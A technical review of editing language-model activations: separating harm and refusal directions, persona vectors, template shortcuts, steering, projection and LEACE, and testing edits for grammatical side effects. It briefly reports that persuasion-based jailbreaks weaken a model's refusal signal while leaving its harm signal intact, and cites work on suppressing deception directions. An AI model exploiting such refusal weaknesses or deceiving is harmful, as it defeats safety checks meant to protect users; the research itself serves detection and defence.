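Reading the harm signal separately from the refusal signal can help detect attempts to get around a model's safety training, because some of these attempts weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal largely intact. Zhao and colleagues report that a detector based on Qwen2's harm clusters recognised 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

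Later studies confirm that harm and refusal have separate directions, though the results vary between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the judgements of one Qwen model and 23% of those of a Llama model, so the direction influences the judgement but doesn't fully control it. In a further comparison of four models, refusal depended on harm in only two. It seemed to depend on moral content more broadly in the third, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

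*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harm was easiest to read at layer 9 of a multilingual model, close to where the language of the request was hardest to identify. The accuracy of a language probe fell from 99.6% at layer 1 to 40% at layer 11, then recovered to 96% by layer 18 (chance was 17%). This is encouraging for editing the harm signal without affecting grammar. The change in the vectors that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and it grew about 37-fold between layers 4 and 18.

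### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy. Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding these vectors in 2025, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it needs only a plain-language description of the trait. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the steps. Researchers ask a model the same questions under two kinds of instruction, one encouraging the trait and one asking the model to be helpful. A judge model scores how strongly each response shows the trait, and another score measures coherence. The researchers then discard unsuitable responses, average each group's hidden vectors at every layer, and subtract one average from the other.

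Developers can monitor a trait by measuring how far new vectors extend along this direction, and they can subtract the direction to suppress the trait. But the two groups of responses differ in wording as well as character. Sycophantic answers probably contain more praise, exclamations and sentences about "you", and the average difference will include all of these. The deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same statement after both instructions, but that isn't possible if the trait has to show in the response.

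The labels are also broader than the behaviour they are based on. The description of "evil" in *Steering at the Source* (2026) includes malice, deception, cruelty and pleasure in human pain. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted a model's evil responses into four types and found that two of them, attacks on people after a challenge and harm justified by ideals, were rare. Removing this "evil" direction could leave harm justified by ideals untouched.

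A trait might not have its own direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that directions for ready-made roles rivalled one built specifically to reduce sycophancy. Finding a direction that changes a trait therefore doesn't show that the trait is stored only there.

### Sentence templates as cues to the subject

A value direction can pick up grammar if the examples used to find it share sentence patterns, and models learn to associate such patterns with topics. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" might give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern of parts of speech but makes no sense.

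To test this, the researchers trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each domain of facts had its own template. Every prompt stated only that two things were related, so the wording gave no direct clue to the domain. The researchers then either reworded the prompts or put a fact from one domain into another domain's template. The table shows accuracy with the original domain's template, then with the other template.

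| Wording | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words of the same classes | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Replacing words with synonyms or antonyms hardly affected accuracy, even though the antonyms reversed the prompt's meaning. Changing the template cut accuracy by roughly half. Larger models handled paraphrases better, but not foreign templates. The "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is not typical. With random words, the models were right at most 27% of the time, so the template alone was seldom enough.

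Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models with ordinary training. On a task of classifying the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with synonyms in "in-domain" templates and 0.48 in "cross-domain" ones, and GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers defined in-domain templates as those where the model had answered the original prompt correctly. A model that fails on a prompt will often fail again when a few words change, whatever the reason for the first failure. The researchers call the GPT-4o result speculative because they don't know whether the model trained on the data in question. They also report that associations between templates and subjects can affect whether a model refuses harmful requests.

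The remedy when computing a harm direction is to match the phrasing of the harmful and harmless examples. If half of the harmful requests begin with "Can you tell me how to", half of the harmless ones should too.

### Three ways to edit a hidden vector

Steering adds a direction to the hidden vectors while the model writes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, give the formula as

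**h**′ = **h** + α*n***v**,

where **v** has length 1, *n* adjusts for the typical size of vectors at that layer, and α is the strength. A negative α suppresses the behaviour. Raising a temporal SAE's feature, as Bhalla and colleagues did, is a form of steering.

Projection, which Acevedo and colleagues used to delete their centroids, subtracts a vector's component along **v**:

**h**′ = **h** − (**h**·**v**)**v**.

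The third method is least-squares concept erasure, which *LEACE* (2023) introduced. It starts from vectors **x** with labels, such as harmful and harmless, and computes

*r*(**x**) = **x** − **W**⁺**PW**(**x** − **m**).

Here **m** is the average of all the vectors. The matrix **W** rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. **P** then picks out the directions along which the labelled groups have different averages, and **W**⁺ undoes the rescaling. After the subtraction, all the groups have the same average. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess if and only if the group averages are equal, and that no other linear edit achieves this with a smaller average change to the vectors.

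The three methods affect grammar differently if the grammar direction is not perpendicular to the value direction. Suppose harm lies along **v** = (1, 0) and grammatical number along **g** = (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them is 0.6. A sentence's vector is the sum of a harm term, which is **v** if the sentence is harmful and −**v** if it is harmless, and a number term, which is **g** if its subject is plural and −**g** if it is singular.

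| Sentence | Original | After projection | After LEACE | After steering by −2**v** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plural | (1.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| Harmful, singular | (0.4, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−1.6, −0.8) |
| Harmless, plural | (−0.4, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (−2.4, 0.8) |
| Harmless, singular | (−1.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−3.6, −0.8) |

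Before projection, a plural sentence differs from its singular counterpart by (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Projection leaves (0, 1.6), with length 1.6, so the grammatical contrast keeps 80% of its length. In general it keeps √(1 − *c*²), where *c* is the cosine of the angle between **g** and the removed direction. A later component that reads number along **g** loses more, because the difference it receives falls from 2 to 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28, or 64% of the original.

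Steering leaves the contrast at full length but moves every vector, which can be worse. It changes the harmless plural sentence's score along **g** from 0.4 to −0.8, so a component that treats positive scores as plural would now make the verb singular.

LEACE removes harm and leaves number untouched because the two vary independently in these four sentences. If harmful sentences were more often plural, number would help predict harm, and LEACE would have to remove that information too. With a correlation of 0.5, it would subtract half of **g** from every harmful sentence and add half of **g** to every harmless one. Matching the examples for grammar therefore also protects grammar during the edit.

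*MidSteer* (2026) shows that projection is the special case of LEACE in which the data have a mean of zero and vary equally in all directions. Hidden vectors usually don't meet these conditions. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a related method, SPLINCE, also preserves the covariance between the vectors and a second label. Researchers could use grammatical number or word class as this label. None of these methods guarantees that a value is completely removed. A nonlinear probe may still detect it, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that even a linear score may rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance.

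### What edits cost

An edit that damages grammar can make a model much worse at predicting text. *LEACE* erased word class at every layer and measured prediction in bits per byte, where lower is better. For LLaMA-7B, the figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between directions raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting with token frequencies alone. Much of the apparent damage from a careless edit can therefore come from information the method removes by accident.

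Erasing a socially relevant property can do much less damage. When LEACE removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, the accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap in its accuracy between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. However, the classifier used vectors BERT had already produced, so this test doesn't show whether the model could still choose between "he" and "she" when writing.

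Steering often damages fluency. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tried to make four models write about each of 60 concepts. On models without chat training, the steering methods that worked also made the text much less fluent, typically through repetition. One output began "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" and went on in the same way. On chat versions of the same models, steering towards a concept barely worked. Steering was, however, more effective than prompting or further training at reducing toxic language.

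Many steering studies check fluency with perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. Across 48 combinations of model and method, Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between the perplexity of the generated text and its fluency as judged by a large model. Text that keeps repeating a word is easy to predict, so it can have low perplexity without being fluent. The share of distinct words in a text tracked fluency far better, with a correlation of 0.81. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem with perplexity when steering made one model repeat "contentment", and also reports that steering could make Qwen2.5 switch into Chinese.

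Perplexity is more informative when researchers run the steered model on fixed, human-written text, since the model can't lower its score by repeating itself. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) did this with Wikipedia text while suppressing directions for deception. At strengths 0.5, 1 and 1.5, perplexity was 5.23, 7.28 and 13.85 with a direction for instructed fabrication computed at the end of the prompt, and 7.99, 48.17 and 276 with the corresponding direction computed from the response. Random directions left perplexity near its normal level, so the size of the shift alone doesn't explain the damage. Directions from response tokens may contain more of what the model uses to produce the next word, though the study's figures don't establish the reason. The response directions also changed deception less.

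Mild steering can do little damage. *VISPA* (2026), which steers models towards different human values, reports a perplexity of 16.05, compared with 13.98 without steering. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering towards a wide range of traits and roles gave an average coherence score of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Steering also scored lower on relevance to the topic, at 44.0 compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompt.

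Evidence is mixed on whether steering preserves unrelated knowledge. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) added a direction for weddings and reported that the model kept its general knowledge on a large set of factual sentences, although fluency in its sentiment experiments was 1.5 to 3 times worse. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found that even weak steering made Llama 3 8B worse at predicting text on almost all the topics tested. It also raised an SAE feature for French in Gemma 2 2B and found that, of the texts sampled, prediction worsened most on one in Dutch.

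Few of these measurements concern grammar itself. Macocco and colleagues compare how often each word class occurs before and after an edit. This can detect that a text has lost its verbs, but not that a verb disagrees with its subject. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a more specific grammatical side effect. When researchers strongly steered a model to put the system's instructions above the user's, one response drifted into the future tense. The steering direction evidently had some effect on tense, even though obeying the system doesn't require the future tense.

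Researchers can limit some of the damage by keeping edited vectors close to normal ones. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) restores each vector's original length after steering, limits how far it extends along the steering direction, and reports a consistent benefit. In the two-number example, though, restoring the length would not undo the change from plural to singular that steering caused.

### Predicting damage from the angle between directions

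The example suggests measuring the cosine between a value direction and a grammar direction before editing. A general direction for grammaticality seems to exist. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, computed such directions in 25 models from grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, as Marks and Tegmark had done for truth. A direction computed on one set of minimal pairs worked on another set 55.9% of the time on average, even though most of those sets tested different phenomena. It worked for properties such as truth and plausibility only 11.2% of the time. The direction also still worked when the grammatical training sentences were improbable and the ungrammatical ones probable.

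This is consistent with Hardy and Padó's failure to find a general feature for errors, because a direction can combine many features. It also suggests that models represent well-formedness mostly separately from truth. But a vector can be far from the boundary of ungrammaticality and still have the wrong number, so researchers would also need the cosine with directions for number, tense and other properties.

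Even a small cosine between two directions doesn't guarantee that steering with one will leave the other's behaviour unchanged. Ong and colleagues steered three models with directions for about 50 behaviours and measured the effect on 67, such as thoroughness and refusal. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a side effect. The cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%. One reason is that the effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine is the same in both cases, so it can't predict both results.

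Later layers also transform the vector **v** that an edit adds. Ong and colleagues estimated this transformation from ordinary text as a matrix **A** and predicted the side effect as (**Av**)·**p**, where **p** is a probe for the other behaviour a few layers further on. This gave the right sign for 68 to 78% of the strongest predicted effects, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The same calculation with a probe for grammatical number would be a better warning of damage to grammar than the cosine at the layer of the edit.

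### Removing unwanted SAE features

Researchers can also examine the SAE features that a model uses for a task and remove the irrelevant ones, instead of removing one direction computed from labels. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested this on a classifier that used Pythia-70M's vectors to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either gender or profession. The researchers estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's answer, inspected the influential ones, and set to zero those that a person judged irrelevant to profession. They needed no examples of male nurses or female professors.

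The table shows accuracy on balanced test data, in per cent. For gender, 50 is chance, and lower is better. The last column gives the lowest accuracy on profession among the combinations of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Unwanted features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Unwanted features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
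| Best comparison using neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |

Editing features gave a cleaner result than editing neurons, as one would expect if gender and profession are represented as different directions across the same neurons. But this result comes from a classifier. In a model that generates text, the features for "she" and "her" also serve grammar, so removing them to eliminate a stereotype could damage pronoun agreement.

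Marks and colleagues also found that, in the same model, fewer than 100 features and other components accounted for most of its performance on subject–verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating only a few of those features destroyed the ability, so an edit that happens to include one of them could damage grammar much more than its size suggests.

Languages with grammatical gender make the overlap harder to avoid. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (2019) applied a projection designed to remove social bias to Italian word vectors. The measured gender bias of nouns for objects fell to zero, but the similarities between the words hardly changed, so gender information remained elsewhere in the vectors.

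### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Removing features worked because the researchers had located what the classifier used. For facts, however, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that knowing the location was almost no help in editing. They located 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using causal tracing. This method adds noise to the name in a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer answers "France". It then restores the original outputs of the feed-forward networks in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

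The researchers then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one feed-forward network so that the model gives a new, false answer. If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, edits there should work best. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the tracing result and the success of the edit had a slight negative correlation of −0.13. Tracing alone explained 1.6% of the variation in success, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

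This is partly because ROME reached at least 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods, measures and models. Tracing predicted success somewhat better when the edit itself resembled the tracing experiment, but even then the choice of layer mattered far more. A plausible explanation is that an edit can succeed without altering the stored fact. Since each layer adds to the vector, a strong new signal can outweigh the old one regardless of where the old one originates.

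Later results fit this distinction between where information is readable and where a change takes effect. In the multilingual model of *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, adding the harm direction at layer 10, near the point where harm was easiest to read, affected refusal, but the effect disappeared before the output. In BERT, erasing word class did the most damage at layer 11, although probes read word class best from earlier layers. Locating components was more useful for editing in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Amplifying three attention heads that help connect displaced phrases to their verbs improved the model's accuracy on minimal pairs involving such phrases, or kept it level where it was already near its maximum. These heads were chosen for their role in the computation, which is more relevant to editing than a high probe score.

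### Testing an edit

A value edit should work however a user words the request. Hase and colleagues' measures can be adapted to test such edits. Their paraphrase score measures whether the new answer also appears when the prompt changes from "is located in" to "is situated in", and their neighbourhood score measures whether an edit about Paris leaves facts about Marseille unchanged. For an edit to refusal, the paraphrases should include different sentence templates, and the neighbours should be harmless requests that share words with harmful ones, like the one about the frozen process.

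Negation needs its own prompt pairs, with negation equally common among the harmful and harmless prompts. An edit should make the model treat "How can I humiliate my colleague?" as harmful without doing the same to "How can I avoid humiliating my colleague?" In other pairs, the negated prompt is the harmful one, as with "Write an advert that doesn't mention the car's faulty brakes" and a harmless version that does mention them. An edit that responds to negation itself would get one of these pairs wrong.

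Tests in other languages should measure separately whether a model represents harmfulness and whether it acts on that representation. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) does this by computing a harm direction for each language, measuring how well it separates harmful from harmless requests, and then adding or removing it to see whether refusals change. Applying the English direction unchanged to the other languages would show whether an edit depends on meaning or on the English wording used to compute it.

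To check for damage to grammar, researchers can run *BLiMP* (2019) before and after the edit, at the strength they intend to use. They should compare the result with the effect of a random direction of the same length. They should also report each phenomenon separately, because a fall of 20 points on one of the 67 sets lowers the overall average by only 0.3 points. An edit against violence may disturb verbs like "threaten" more than those in ordinary test sentences, so researchers should add pairs about the subject of the edit, such as "The guards threaten the prisoner" and "The guards threatens the prisoner". Li and Kim used similar collections for Russian and Chinese, which could reveal damage that English tests would miss because English has few endings.

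The scores should include the size of the model's preference as well as its accuracy. Suppose a model gives "are" 150 times the probability of "is" after "The keys", and an edit reduces this to three times. The model still passes the test, but when it samples between the two words, it will now write "The keys is" a quarter of the time.
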